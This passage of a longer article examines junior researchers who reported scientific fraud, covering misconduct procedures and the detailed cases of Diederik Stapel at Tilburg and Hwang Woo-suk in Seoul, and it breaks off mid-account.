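# Junior Lab Members Who Reported Scientific Fraud: What They Saw, What It Cost Them, and Whether AI Research Agents Have an Equivalent

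## How a laboratory divides its work, and who can see the data being made

Research misconduct means fabricating, falsifying or plagiarising scientific work. Universities and funders have formal procedures for dealing with it, but these start only after someone raises a suspicion. In several of the largest frauds of recent decades, that person was a student, a postdoc or a former lab member. Three young researchers reported Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist, in 2011, and a former team member exposed Hwang Woo-suk, a South Korean stem-cell researcher, in 2005.

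Experimental work usually happens in groups. The principal investigator is the senior scientist who heads the group, holds its grants and supervises its members. Those members include students, research assistants, technicians and postdocs (researchers with a doctorate, usually on contracts of a few years). These junior lab members depend on the principal investigator for their job, degree or reference. A whistleblower is someone who reports suspected wrongdoing in their own organisation to a person or body able to act on it.

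Often only the people working on a project know the details of how it was done. Kalichman (2001), in *Whistleblowing*, a teaching text on research ethics, concludes that misconduct in such a project will come to light only if someone close to it speaks up. That is a little too strong, because journal editors have caught false data from outside, though they needed unusual access to do it. AI systems now plan and run research tasks too, sometimes from the question to the written paper, and these projects may have no student doing the work who could notice anything wrong.

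### Fabrication, falsification, raw data and process access

The Department of Health and Human Services revised its definitions of research misconduct in *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), which applies to American institutions that take research money from the Public Health Service. Fabrication is "making up data or results and recording or reporting them," as when a technician writes down maze times for mice that never ran. Falsification is manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data, so that the record misstates the research, as when a postdoc drops the four slowest mice and presents the rest as the whole group. Honest error and differences of opinion do not count as misconduct. A finding of misconduct also requires evidence that the person more likely than not acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

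HHS says a research record can include "raw data" but does not define raw data. The term usually means the first record of a measurement, before any cleaning or analysis, such as the notebook page on which a student wrote "mouse 14, 38 seconds".

A person has process access when they are in a position to see whether and how the data were produced, not only the finished dataset or paper. The animal technician who knows that the cages held twenty mice has it, whatever number the paper gives. This differs from having access to the raw data, which people can also fabricate. An outsider who receives a notebook full of invented times may well believe it, but the technician would not.

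In one of the teaching cases that Kalichman reprints, a first-year postdoc tells the head of her laboratory that a colleague made up most of the data in a prominent paper because a key assay (a measuring procedure) was not working. She found out when she tried to use the assay herself, and did not need to see a data file.

### One finding, from design to print

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a compound helps old mice learn a maze. The principal investigator and a postdoc decide how many mice to use, what dose to give, and what counts as learning. No data exist yet, and everyone who later signs the paper may know the plan.

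A technician or doctoral student, often alone in the room, then runs the mice for some weeks and either writes down the time of each run or has a camera save it to a file. Next, the student or an assistant copies the times into a spreadsheet, gives each animal a code and leaves out the runs in which the camera failed. There are now two records of the experiment, and only someone who can see both can tell whether they match.

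The student or postdoc also runs the statistics on the spreadsheet and draws the graphs. The principal investigator commonly first sees the result as a slide at the weekly meeting. Some investigators ask to see the notebook, but others don't because they have a dozen projects going.

The person who did most of the work writes the first draft and becomes first author. The principal investigator revises it and, in many fields, is listed last. Most co-authors join partway through and see the experiment only from that point. A statistician receives the spreadsheet, while a collaborator in another city who supplied the compound may receive only the draft. The journal's editor then sends the manuscript to a few outside reviewers, who read roughly what the public will read.

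Large studies of contribution statements, the paragraphs in which authors list who did what, are consistent with this pattern. *Behind the Byline* (Assraf and Fire, 2025) sorted the statements of more than 400,000 articles into 14 kinds of task. Authors near the front of the list did most of the hands-on work, such as investigation, software and formal analysis, while those near the end did most of the supervision and fundraising. Reviewing and editing the text was the most common task in almost every position, so the manuscript may be the main thing many co-authors handled. The author with the most tasks had about 2.3 times as many as the author with the fewest on two-author papers, and 4.7 times as many on twenty-author papers.

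Position in an author list is only a rough guide to rank. *Task specialization across research careers*, a study based on 70,694 papers in medicine and the life sciences, uses time since first publication instead. Performing experiments varied more with career stage than any other task. Researchers in their first five years did it most, and the share fell as they grew more senior. But both studies rely on what authors say they did, so they can't show whether someone who claimed to have supervised an experiment ever looked at the notebook.

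The senior researcher can also be the one who produces the data. Stapel gave his students finished datasets, so only he could see how the data were made.

### What reviewers see, and what they get if they ask

Reviewers can ask to see the raw data behind a manuscript. In *Journal policies and editors' opinions on peer review*, 200 of 210 editors were willing to support such a request, though about one in six of them wanted a compelling reason first. Few editors at journals without compulsory data sharing would make acceptance depend on the response to the request.

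Many reviewers do not ask for data. When a conference did not require it, most of the early-career reviewers in *Open science practices among early-career human-computer interaction researchers in the US* judged the methods section instead. Chakravorti, Koneru and Rajtmajer (2025), in *Reproducibility and replicability in research*, surveyed 452 professors in the United States and India, and one engineer was unwilling to run authors' code when reviewing because of a lack of time. Asking for data is also awkward, and the editors of *EXCLI Journal*, in *Guidelines for sharing individual level patient data*, worry that honest authors will read a request as distrust. They have also received a few manuscripts that they seriously suspected were based on fabricated data, and they warn that such manuscripts can be hard to recognise.

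Two journals have tried insisting on raw data. In *No raw data, no science*, Miyakawa (2020) reports that as editor-in-chief of *Molecular Brain* he handled 180 manuscripts and asked for raw data on 41 of them before review, typically because the results looked too good. Of those 41, 21 were withdrawn, and he rejected 19 of the other 20 for insufficient data. He chose manuscripts that looked suspicious, so the figures are weak evidence about papers in general, and a withdrawal doesn't prove fraud, since another journal might have asked for less. Still, without his requests, all 41 might have gone to reviewers who would not have known that data were missing.

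In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2020), the anaesthetist John Carlisle examined a larger sample, 526 clinical trials that the journal *Anaesthesia* received over three years. For 153 of them he obtained patient-level data, typically a table with a row for each patient. He called a trial a "zombie" if its data had no credibility left. When he had only the summary tables, which are what an ordinary reviewer sees, he judged just 1% of trials to be zombies and 2% to have flawed data, according to Medical Brief, a South African medical news site. When he had patient-level data, the odds that he would judge a trial a zombie were 79 times as high. That figure needs some caution, because Carlisle alone judged the trials and the 153 may not have resembled the rest.

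The same journal later asked for data more widely. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2025) followed 68 trials that *Anaesthesia* had sent to review, and researchers supplied patient-level data for 59 of them. Researchers on six trials reported their own mistakes once the request arrived, which is a point in favour of asking everybody. In 51 of the 59 cases, the data came as an Excel file, which is usually produced at the entry step. An editor can search such a file for repeated blocks of numbers or for values too regular to be real, but cannot learn from it whether a given patient ever came to the clinic. Only someone who was there, or who holds records that the suspect did not control, can check that.

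### What a junior member depends on

The people who see the data being made are mostly junior, and they depend heavily on the principal investigator. Their salary often comes out of the principal investigator's grant and may end with it. A doctoral student usually needs the supervisor's approval to submit a thesis. The notebooks, samples and files normally stay with the laboratory, so a student who leaves after a quarrel may leave years of work behind. The principal investigator has the most say in who becomes first author, and later writes the references that junior members need whenever they apply for their next post. For researchers from abroad, the right to stay in the country can also depend on the appointment.

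References and first authorships matter so much because few people stay in research without moving up. *Task specialization across research careers* also estimates that, among scientists five to fifteen years past their first paper, 84% of those with a leading profile (designing studies, writing papers) reached the next career stage, compared with 30% of those who mainly ran experiments and analysed data. A statistical model assigned the profiles, so these are not direct counts, but the gap is large. A supervisor's backing is one of the usual ways to move into a leading role.

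Reporting misconduct is risky even when the complaint is correct. If the university upholds the complaint and closes the laboratory, its students lose their supervisor, their funding and perhaps the data for their theses. Kalichman quotes the US National Academy of Sciences as saying that a witness to misconduct has "an unmistakable obligation to act", but doubts whether it is fair to place that obligation on scientists in training, given what may happen to them.

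### The route of a report

Kalichman advises starting by asking questions of fellow students, senior members of the group, an ombudsman (a neutral official who hears concerns informally) or the suspect. Confidentiality at this stage depends on trust. HHS counts a disclosure as an allegation only if it reaches an institutional or HHS official, so HHS protections don't cover a worry that a student shares with a labmate.

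The complaint usually goes next to the head of department or a dean, who passes it to the university's research integrity officer. A junior member can also go to the officer directly. The procedure after that varies by country and funder. For research funded by the US Public Health Service, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has set out detailed stages for handling allegations received from 1 January 2026. During the case, the institution must limit disclosure of the complainant's identity, as far as possible, to people who need to know it. It must also take all reasonable and practical steps to protect a complainant who acted in good faith from retaliation, such as dismissal or threats.

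The officer first makes a quick assessment of whether the allegation fits the definition of misconduct, concerns research covered by the rule and is specific enough to follow up. If so, the institution opens an inquiry, a short check, normally of no more than 90 days, on whether there is a case to examine. By the time the inquiry starts, the institution has to notify the accused in writing and, where it can, secure the notebooks and files. The notice need not name the complainant, but in a laboratory of six people, a description of the disputed experiment may be enough to show who complained.

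When the inquiry ends, the university must give the accused its report, but it doesn't have to tell the complainant the result. HHS requires the inquiry report sent to its Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which oversees these cases, to include the complainant's name and position. Together, these rules seem to put the name in a document that the accused receives, though a university may black it out because of the need-to-know limit.

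The investigation, which is the full examination, must start within 30 days of the decision to hold one and finish within 180 days unless ORI grants more time. Investigators must interview the complainant and record and transcribe the interview. The accused may not attend but receives the transcript, so the complainant is very unlikely to be anonymous to the accused by this stage. HHS had also proposed transcripts for the earlier stages, but dropped the idea after commenters objected, partly because it could discourage people from reporting.

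A senior university official, who cannot also be the integrity officer, then makes the final decision, which ends the limit on disclosing identities. The university sends its record to ORI, which can accept the outcome, send the case back or make its own finding. ORI also takes allegations directly from individuals, but it may refer those allegations to the university where the accused works.

The inquiry, the interval after it and the investigation take 300 days in total if everyone keeps to the timetable, and a doctoral student who reports fraud may spend that time in the laboratory under investigation. We therefore ask, about every junior lab member who reported fraud, what they could see that co-authors, reviewers and officials could not, and what they lost by reporting it.

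## Tilburg, 2011: the three young researchers who reported Diederik Stapel

Diederik Stapel became a professor of social psychology at Tilburg University in the Netherlands in 2006 and dean of his faculty in September 2010. He had published in nearly all the leading journals of his field and taught his department's course on research ethics. In late August 2011, three young researchers told the head of the department that they suspected him of falsifying data. By 9 September, the university had suspended him and appointed a committee to find out how far the fraud went.

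Stapel had previously worked in Amsterdam and Groningen, so the universities there appointed committees too. The three committees, named after their chairmen (Levelt in Tilburg, Noort in Groningen, Drenth in Amsterdam), examined everything he had published since 1994. Their joint final report, *Falende wetenschap* ("Failing science"; Commissies Levelt, Noort en Drenth, 2012), established fraud in 55 publications. No original data survived from his Amsterdam years, so the Drenth committee could only look for improbable statistics. It found strong signs of fraud in seven articles from that period. Stapel said through his lawyer that he remembered no fraud in Amsterdam.

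### A data collection that only Stapel saw

The first part of a typical study at Tilburg was real. Stapel and a junior researcher, usually a master's student, a PhD student or a postdoc, met one to one and worked out a theory and an experiment to test it. The junior researcher then prepared all the materials, including instructions for whoever would run the sessions, questionnaires, and sweets for the pupils who took part. Stapel often also asked for a table of the expected results.

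At this point Stapel took over. He said he had excellent contacts at schools around the country that were happy to run such studies in consultation with him personally, sometimes with paid assistants. He said that in return he gave talks at the schools and occasionally donated computers and projectors. None of this happened. As he later told the Levelt committee, he loaded the questionnaires and the chocolate bars into his car and dumped them in a container. Then he sat at his computer with a blank questionnaire and made up a data file. A few weeks later the junior researcher received the complete file, or sometimes just tables of averages and test results, and could start writing the paper.

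The junior researcher therefore knew the design in detail and could analyse the results, but could not see how the data were collected. To check that, the researcher would have had to find the school. In the interim report, *Interim-rapportage inzake door prof. dr. D.A. Stapel gemaakte inbreuk op wetenschappelijke integriteit* (Commissie Levelt, 2011), the Groningen committee describes questionnaires that Stapel claimed to have given to schools or groups of people that did not exist or that nobody could find afterwards.

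Stapel had other ways to explain where data came from. He told people in Tilburg that the laboratory in Groningen could collect the data, and told people in Groningen the reverse. When a colleague described an interesting project, he might say he had an old, unused dataset that fit it perfectly. He also invented an entire study supposedly run at a railway station, and the co-author who helped write it up never received the data.

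Some of Stapel's PhD students collected their own data. At Tilburg these studies did not lead to publications, because the results were much less interesting than those in the files Stapel supplied. A student who left the data collection to him would therefore have seemed to be doing better research than one who collected data personally.

The Groningen theses are some evidence that whether a thesis contained fraud depended on who controlled the data. The committees counted thirteen theses there by students whom Stapel officially supervised, and found no fraud in six. For those six, either Stapel was the supervisor in name only or the student had managed all the data from beginning to end. The committees recommended that PhD students in experimental psychology should, as a rule, collect, manage and analyse their own data.

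### Real data, altered before the student received them

In Groningen, many of Stapel's PhD students had real participants in their studies. Stapel offered the students an assistant to type in the completed questionnaires. The student told Stapel what results to expect, and the assistant then sent the data file straight to him. He sometimes altered it before passing it on to the student.

The students mostly saw getting data from Stapel as a luxury because it saved them a lot of time, and some were jealous of others whose data looked better. Stapel told the Noort committee he had been convinced he was helping his students by getting them quickly through data collection, the most tedious part of research. On at least one occasion, he took a dataset back after a journal had commented on the paper. It later turned out that he had added about ten observations, after which the data neatly confirmed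 every hypothesis.

The assistant had the file as it was before Stapel changed it and the PhD student had the changed version, but neither had any obvious reason to send the other a copy. The Levelt, Noort and Drenth committees obtained both versions of some of these files, and comparing them showed what Stapel had changed. This is better evidence than an improbable result, because people can argue that an improbable result arose by chance.

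For invented studies, the committees had no earlier version of the data to compare, so they relied on Stapel's admissions, co-authors' memories, and oddities in the files. Copied data, for example, were hard to see when the rows were ordered by participant number, but became visible when the statisticians sorted them by score. Some files had no missing answers, although people nearly always skip something on a paper questionnaire.

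The completed questionnaires would have been the best way to check whether a data file had been altered. The Levelt committee reviewed 46 articles about experiments and had data for 38 of them, but it had completed questionnaires for only two.

### How Stapel stopped questions

Stapel did not welcome critical questions about data collection at laboratory meetings and made it clear when people should stop asking them. Several PhD students told the Levelt committee that he used his power to silence them. When one master's student found suspicious patterns in her data, he told her that if she wanted a job there, she had to show she could finish something and should just write up the results.

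Another time, Stapel saw boxes of completed questionnaires in the room of a PhD student from a different department and wanted her to throw them away. She said she had to keep them for five years. He told her this was unnecessary and that anyone who wanted to commit fraud would manage it anyway.

Stapel was also a close friend to many of the people he supervised. They had dinner at his house and went to the theatre with him. If one of them asked a critical question about the data, he treated it as a lack of trust. The committees think this closeness made it hard for a junior researcher to see his reaction as anything other than well-meant criticism from a senior colleague. Stapel told the Levelt committee that he did not recognise himself in the picture of a manipulator.

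### What the three noticed

The committees write only that the three researchers gathered enough detail over months of observation to show that something was wrong. The three said more about those months in an anonymous interview with the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* in January 2012. Tilburg University's newspaper, *Univers*, summarised the interview in English in *Informers in the Stapel case speak out*, and ShareStats, a collection of statistics exam questions, uses a translated passage from the *Volkskrant* article.

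In that passage one of the three, whom the article calls Jesse, describes a project of three experiments that Stapel was going to arrange at his schools. In less than a month Jesse had the results, which matched everything he and Stapel had predicted and showed a large effect. He thought results that good were impossible, because he never got them himself.

At first the three had not doubted Stapel. They had a good impression of him, and initially only joked about the improbably perfect correlations. They grew more suspicious when they saw that some participants in a study supposedly done at a secondary school were 19 years old. When they asked Stapel about this, he replied that the study had probably taken place at a university. According to Univers, they attributed some other inconsistencies to typing errors.

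A 19-year-old at a Dutch secondary school is unusual but possible, since some pupils repeat a year. Stapel's answer was more suspicious than the ages, because he had supposedly arranged the study himself and should have known whether it took place at a school or a university. A journal reviewer who noticed the ages might have received the same answer and assumed the manuscript contained a mistake, but someone who had heard Stapel say the study took place at a school had reason to doubt his answer.

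In January 2011, Jesse calculated a statistic called Cronbach's alpha for one of Stapel's datasets. The result was 0.45, but he would have expected more than 0.9. According to ShareStats, this was his first concrete sign that Stapel was deceiving everybody, and he could not sleep. The three then recalculated the results of other experiments by Stapel and repeatedly found relationships that were less perfect than the ones he had given.

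Stapel seems not to have taken the trouble to make his invented figures consistent. He told the Levelt committee that he had no system for fabricating data, and that he changed things quickly because he did not really want to know about it himself. That may be why the three found so many discrepancies with fairly simple calculations.

### What an alpha of 0.45 means

Psychologists often measure something like anxiety with several questions and add up the answers. If the questions all measure anxiety, a person who scores high on one should tend to score high on the others. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistent the answers are in this sense. *Using and Interpreting Cronbach's Alpha* (University of Virginia Library) gives this formula, in which k is the number of questions:

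α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the questions / variance of the total score)

Variance measures how much scores differ from person to person. Suppose a questionnaire has ten questions, and we rescale the answers so that each question has a variance of 1. The ten variances then add up to 10. If the answers to different questions are unrelated, the variance of the total score is also 10, and alpha is zero.

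If the answers are related, people who score high on one question also score high on others, so the totals spread out more. With ten questions, the variance of the total is 10 plus 90 times the average correlation between two questions. An average correlation of 0.5 makes the variance 55, so alpha is 10/9 × (1 − 10/55), or about 0.91. For an alpha of 0.45, the variance must be about 16.8, which means an average correlation of about 0.08. A pupil's answer to one question would then be almost no help in predicting the same pupil's answer to the next. These figures are an illustration, since Stapel's study may have used a different number of questions.

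An inconsistent questionnaire also limits how strongly its total score can correlate with anything else. In the standard theory of measurement, a score is the sum of a true value and random error, and its reliability is the share of its variance that comes from the true value. Because the error is unrelated to anything else, the score's correlation with another measure can be at most the square root of the reliability, even if the true value correlates perfectly with that measure. If the reliability is 0.45, the limit is about 0.67.

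Researchers also express the size of an effect as the percentage of variance it explains, which is the square of the correlation. The limit is then 45%. The committees used this rule themselves, treating an effect larger than the reliability of the measure as a possible sign of fraud. In some of Stapel's publications, the experimental condition explained 85% or 95% of the variance. Students at Tilburg checked recent issues of two journals in which he often published and found an average of 22%, with four out of five values below 35%.

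Made-up data can easily combine a low alpha with a large effect. Someone could invent ten answers for each pupil by typing them at random, but making those in the experimental group higher on every question by 0.57 standard deviations. When he adds up the ten answers, the random variation partly cancels out while the small differences accumulate. The two groups then differ by 1.8 standard deviations on the total score, compared with an average of about 0.7 in the journals that the students checked. Alpha is 0.45, because the answers are related only through the group he assigned to each pupil. The correlation between group and total score is 0.67, exactly at the limit. Stapel may have worked differently, but someone who cared about the difference between the groups and forgot about the individual pupils would produce roughly this kind of data.

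An alpha of 0.45 doesn't prove fabrication on its own. Jesse said that such a low value almost had to mean that someone had filled in the questionnaires at random, which is too strong. A researcher can also get a low alpha by combining questions about different things, or by forgetting to reverse the scores of questions with the opposite wording. The 0.9 he expected is also demanding as a general standard. Nerbonne, in teaching slides from the University of Groningen, calls anything above 0.7 acceptable and 0.9 very good. When Stapel and his co-authors left a reliability out of a paper, the committees often found that it was too low by the usual standards, for example below 0.60.

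The low alpha was suspicious because the correlations were nearly perfect. Careless answers or bad questions should have produced weak, messy results. Alpha can underestimate reliability when the questions measure several different things, so a correlation slightly above 0.67 would not have been remarkable, but a nearly perfect one would need a better explanation.

Jesse needed the answers to the individual questions to calculate alpha, and reviewers rarely have those answers. But other signs were visible to anybody who read the papers. Some tables contained series of averages identical to several decimal places, and some test results came with impossible p-values (a p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme if there is no real effect). Co-authors who had worked on the data for months and reviewers at leading journals missed these signs. Researchers elsewhere who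 failed to replicate Stapel's experiments often assumed that they lacked his skill, and they could not publish the failures. The three had better access than the reviewers, but they also took seriously signs that others had explained away.

### The report to Zeelenberg

The three reported Stapel to the department about seven months after Jesse's calculation. They used that time to collect more evidence, while Stapel remained dean of their faculty. Univers ends its summary with their decision to make the findings public and confront him. According to the committees, the three took the findings to the head of the department, Marcel Zeelenberg.

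Zeelenberg was not an obviously safe person to tell. Audier recounts in a thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam that on 25 August 2011 Zeelenberg, Stapel and Roos Vonk of Radboud University Nijmegen had issued a press release claiming that meat-eaters were more selfish and less sociable. So the three young researchers were reporting Stapel to someone working with him at about the same time. Zeelenberg could have asked Stapel for an explanation and accepted it, or worried about his own reputation.

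Instead, he immediately told Philip Eijlander, the rector and academic head of the university. Eijlander spoke with the three researchers straight away. The university's executive board suspended Stapel in early September and dismissed him soon afterwards. Stapel admitted to the rector that he had committed fraud in Groningen as well. The Levelt committee could therefore start by working out which publications were affected, rather than spend months deciding whether there was a case. It published its interim report on 31 October, about two months after the three had gone to Zeelenberg.

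### The warnings that came to nothing

Before the three reported Stapel, three other young researchers at Tilburg had raised irregularities in his datasets, and two professors there had noticed data that were "too good to be true". The final report is inconsistent about whom the earlier young researchers told, listing administrators of the faculty in one place and academic staff in psychology in another. Nobody took the matter further.

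The committees partly blame the official complaints procedure. LOWI, the Dutch national body for research integrity, required each university to have a confidential adviser for such complaints and barred board members and deans from the role. At Tilburg, the adviser was the rector. A PhD student was unlikely to approach one of the most powerful people at the university with a suspicion she could not prove.

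Stapel's position also made it harder to report him. When he arrived, the board gave him allowances so unusual for his faculty that it had to pay them through the economics faculty. Nobody checked his expense claims in the usual way, though there was reason to. According to the committees, people in the faculty noticed that the board treated him as untouchable. The committees suggest that this may have contributed to the failure to follow up the earlier reports, but they do not claim to have shown it.

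Most people with a suspicion would therefore have gone to a professor or another colleague nearby and hoped that this person knew what to do. But the committees point out that such a colleague also has a relationship with the suspect.

Something similar had happened in Groningen, either before Stapel left in 2006 or later, while he was still supervising students there. PhD students sometimes remarked to each other that some data looked too good to be true. One of them raised doubts about the quality of the data with a close colleague of Stapel, but did not go to the faculty's confidential adviser for PhD students. The matter went no further because the accusation was serious and there was no strong evidence for it.

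The Noort committee found this conversation remarkable, but could not learn enough about it to conclude that the colleague should have acted. Not all of the group's data looked good, which made the good data less suspicious. People also thought Stapel was exceptionally good at coming up with hypotheses, so it seemed natural that the data confirmed them.

Stapel had arranged things so that his students could not easily get strong evidence of fraud. They could not visit the schools, talk to the assistants or, in many cases, see the original questionnaires. It is reasonable to want such evidence before accusing a professor, but a colleague or a dean did not need to wait for a student to bring it. Either could have obtained it much more easily, for instance by asking Stapel for the name of a school and calling it.

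The successful report differed in at least two ways. The three had prepared it with what the committees call extraordinary care, and they took it to Zeelenberg, who passed it on. We can't tell from this case whether someone else would have acted on the same evidence, or whether Zeelenberg would have acted on a vaguer suspicion. The committees conclude that the three showed more courage, alertness and detective skill than the professors. Tilburg later appointed an independent confidential adviser, a retired professor of criminal law, and began requiring at least two supervisors for every PhD student.

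### What the whistleblowers risked, and what happened to the other students

The committees write that the three, who worked in Stapel's department, had much to lose. If nobody had believed them, they would have been junior researchers who had accused their dean of fraud. Being right also did harm, at least to Jesse, because his project with Stapel was worthless if the data were false. All three also spent months working near a man they suspected, without knowing how it would end.

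The three researchers had some protection. Under Tilburg's rules, the Levelt committee worked behind closed doors and could use what informants told it without naming them. The three also stayed anonymous when they spoke to *de Volkskrant*. The committees describe no retaliation against them. This is weak evidence that reporting Stapel did them no harm, because outsiders cannot follow the careers of people whose names are not public.

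The harm to PhD students who knew nothing of the fraud is better documented. Ten of the theses the committees examined, three from Tilburg and seven from Groningen, contained at least one chapter affected by fraud. In two of the Tilburg theses, every chapter rested on invented data. Another student was due to defend her thesis on 7 October 2011. She postponed the defence on her own initiative when she heard about the fraud, and later withdrew the thesis.

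The committees had to decide whether the students who had graduated should keep their doctorates. They concluded that none of these students had known the data were false or were to blame for not knowing. Commissie Levelt had written in the interim report that it had no sign that any co-author could or should have known. In the final report, the committees thought some co-authors should have been more critical, but they made allowance for the PhD students, who were still learning and whom Stapel had both deceived and trained in careless methods.

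Their careers suffered even though they kept their degrees. Having had Stapel as a supervisor, once a recommendation, now counted against them. The committees found that people affected by the fraud had trouble extending temporary contracts and applying for grants, partly because they had lost publications. Some were demoralised. Others faced a stigma that the committees expected to last and that might hurt them more than they could yet foresee.

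The rectors accepted the committees' advice to be generous to these students, and by November 2012 the universities were talking to them about what they needed. The committees also wanted anybody who requested one of the affected theses to learn that it contained fraudulent data. This warning was necessary to protect other researchers, but it meant readers would keep seeing the student's name linked to Stapel's fraud.

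## Seoul, 2005: Ryu Young-joon and the exposure of Hwang Woo-suk

In June 2005, a young South Korean doctor called Ryu Young-joon emailed a television programme about his former supervisor, Hwang Woo-suk. Hwang was a veterinary scientist at Seoul National University and a national hero for his work on cloning human embryos. Ryu believed that Hwang's newest results were false. He had led the cloning team behind Hwang's first famous paper but left before the second, so he had no data from it to check.

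### What Hwang claimed, and what would have proved it

Embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, and doctors hope to use them to replace damaged tissue, for instance in an injured spinal cord. But a patient's immune system may reject cells from somebody else's embryo. Hwang said he could avoid this by cloning. His team would replace the nucleus of a human egg with the nucleus of one of the patient's body cells, let the egg develop into an early embryo and take stem cells from it. If those cells kept dividing in the laboratory, they would form a cell line that matched the patient genetically.

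Hwang and his co-authors published two papers on this in *Science*. In February 2004 they reported one line, for which they had used 242 eggs. In May 2005 they reported eleven lines, each matched to a patient, from 185 eggs.

The main evidence for such a claim is a DNA fingerprint. To make one, a laboratory counts how many times a short piece of DNA repeats at each of several places in the genome. Everyone has two copies of each place, one from each parent, so a patient might have 11 and 14 repeats at one place and 8 and 9 at the next. A line cloned from that patient should have the same pairs at every place tested, while a line from a spare embryo at a fertility clinic would not, because its DNA comes from two other people.

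The 2004 claim was harder to check because the egg and the body cell supposedly came from the same woman. An egg sometimes starts to develop without sperm or a new nucleus, which biologists call parthenogenesis. The resulting cells contain only her DNA, so they resemble a clone of her, except that they often have the same number twice (11 and 11) where she has two different ones. Hwang's team briefly raised this possibility in the paper, but according to *Rise and fall* (Cyranoski, 2006), experts thought the team's DNA fingerprints made parthenogenesis less likely. The 2005 patients included men, so a genuine match with them would have ruled it out.

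A match proves nothing, however, unless the two samples come from different sources. If someone takes DNA from the patient, divides it between two tubes and labels one of them "stem cells", the fingerprints will match perfectly. The person who filled the tubes would know this, but a reviewer could not detect it from the printed results.

### Ryu's position in the laboratory

Ryu had studied medicine and was interested in treating spinal cord injuries. He joined Hwang's laboratory as a graduate student, and Hwang asked him to lead the human cloning team. He was the only medical doctor there. The historian Buhm Soon Park lists Ryu's duties in *Making matters of fraud* (2020). Ryu recorded the human eggs that arrived from fertility clinics and tracked how the team used them. He also looked after the frozen stem cells, collected the data and drafted the 2004 paper, on which he was second author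 after Hwang.

Ryu knew more about the experiment than most graduate students would, but he may still not have known that the 2004 data were false. Lee (2006), in *‘황우석 교수팀 논문 조작사건’ 전말*, a Korean reporter's timeline of the case, writes that three informants spoke to the television programme between June and September 2005. They complained that the 2004 paper had used eggs from paid donors and from researchers, but they suspected fabrication only in the 2005 paper. One witness later told investigators in the United States that a figure in the 2004 manuscript was not the one the witness had supplied. Hwang or someone close to him had replaced it. So even someone who had produced part of the paper could not be sure what Hwang would publish.

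Ryu had doubts about Hwang's honesty. In *Whistleblower recalls price paid for revealing Hwang Woo-suk's scientific misconduct* (Kang, 2023), he says he thought it odd that Hwang claimed to have cloned a cow but had no paper to support it, and that everybody in the team knew something was wrong but nobody dared to confront Hwang. Junior members could not easily leave either. Ryu told the Associated Press that they needed a letter of recommendation to get another post, and that Hwang gave one only to people who delivered the results he wanted (Lee, 2014, *Cloning whistle-blower*). Ryu found a plausible excuse and left in April 2004 to work at the Korea Cancer Center Hospital.

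### Eggs from women in the laboratory

Hwang needed hundreds of human eggs, and he got some of them from women who worked for him. In May 2003, his team circulated a consent form for voluntary egg donation and collected signatures from female technicians. A Seoul National University committee learned this from eight current and former lab members. The committee also found that Hwang had gone to the hospital with a student who was donating, according to extracts in Bioethics Today's *Hwang Woo-suk Fabrication*. The broadcaster MBC claimed that he had pressed a junior researcher to donate eggs by offering her authorship, as The Korea Times reported in *Hwang Forced Researcher to Donate Eggs* (2006).

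Donating eggs is unpleasant and carries some risk. Peterson (2009), in *Recruitment of Egg Donors by South Korean Stem Cell Researchers*, explains that the woman first has hormone injections, which make her ovaries produce 12 to 20 eggs instead of one. A doctor then passes a long needle through the vagina into each ovary and sucks the eggs out. In the United States, about 10% of women who went through this for fertility treatment developed ovarian hyperstimulation, which is usually mild but can cause blood clots or kidney failure in severe cases.

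Korean regulations already banned egg donations from junior members of a research team. A technician cannot easily refuse the head of the laboratory when her job depends on him, and the signatures would have shown Hwang who had agreed. One of the researchers told Ryu that she regretted donating. She had been afraid of the general anaesthetic and was distressed at having to do cloning experiments with her own egg.

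Ryu knew from his records how many eggs the team used and where they came from. In his master's thesis he looked for an alternative, using immature eggs from ovaries that surgeons had removed for medical reasons. *Nature* reported in May 2004 that two of the egg donors might be members of the laboratory, which Hwang denied. Later, apparently in late 2004, Ryu contacted the Center for Democracy in Science and Technology, a Korean civic group that had already criticised the research. The group feared what Hwang's supporters would do to Ryu, so it waited for a better moment.

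### Why Ryu did not believe the 2005 paper

In spring 2005, Ryu learned that Hwang was about to publish eleven new stem cell lines. The team had used 242 eggs to make its only previous line, and now claimed one line for about every 17 eggs. This success rate shocked scientists elsewhere too, but they had reasons to accept it, because the paper was in a leading journal and Hwang was known to have very skilful technicians and more eggs than anybody else. When other laboratories failed to repeat the 2004 result, many people assumed that those laboratories lacked these advantages.

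Ryu knew the technicians and how much work it took to make one stem cell line. He had left the lab, as had his wife, who also co-authored the 2004 paper. Two other experienced members had moved to the University of Pittsburgh, and a third had taken a post at a medical school. As far as Ryu knew, the only person left from his team was Kim Seon-jong, a relatively inexperienced researcher from MizMedi, a Seoul hospital with a fertility clinic. Ryu could see that exceptionally skilled staff, the usual explanation for Hwang's results, no longer explained them.

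This was a good reason for suspicion but not proof. Ryu had been away for a year, and Hwang could have trained other people or found a better method in that time. Ryu had been able to observe the 2003 experiments as they were done, but not those of 2005, and he had not seen the new cells, the photographs or the tubes of DNA. The researchers who suspected Stapel could at least do calculations on his data files.

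At first Ryu did nothing, because he hoped somebody else would come forward and did not want to risk his medical career. Then he heard that Hwang was planning a clinical trial on a paralysed ten-year-old boy. Ryu had taken the boy's cells himself while he was in Hwang's laboratory, and Hwang had promised the boy that he would walk again. Ryu believed the treatment could kill the boy.

Ryu called professors at Hwang's laboratory several times, but they ignored his calls. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Protection for whistle-blowers*, citing an interview he gave to *Nature*, reports that he did not go to the university or the police because he lacked evidence and worried that his name would get out. This worry was reasonable, since the government had named Hwang its top scientist and given him security guards, and Hwang's opinion could decide whether other researchers got funding. Ryu said in 2014 that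 junior researchers in South Korea still had no formal channel for such reports.

### PD Notebook

On 1 June 2005, Ryu wrote to *PD Notebook*, an investigative programme on MBC, one of the country's main broadcasters. He met its producer, Han Hak-soo, at night in an empty office at his hospital and locked the door. Ryu had no evidence to hand over, but he could tell the journalists what to look for and whom to ask. Han had a business degree and at first could not understand Hwang's paper at all. He later said he had read it more than a hundred times.

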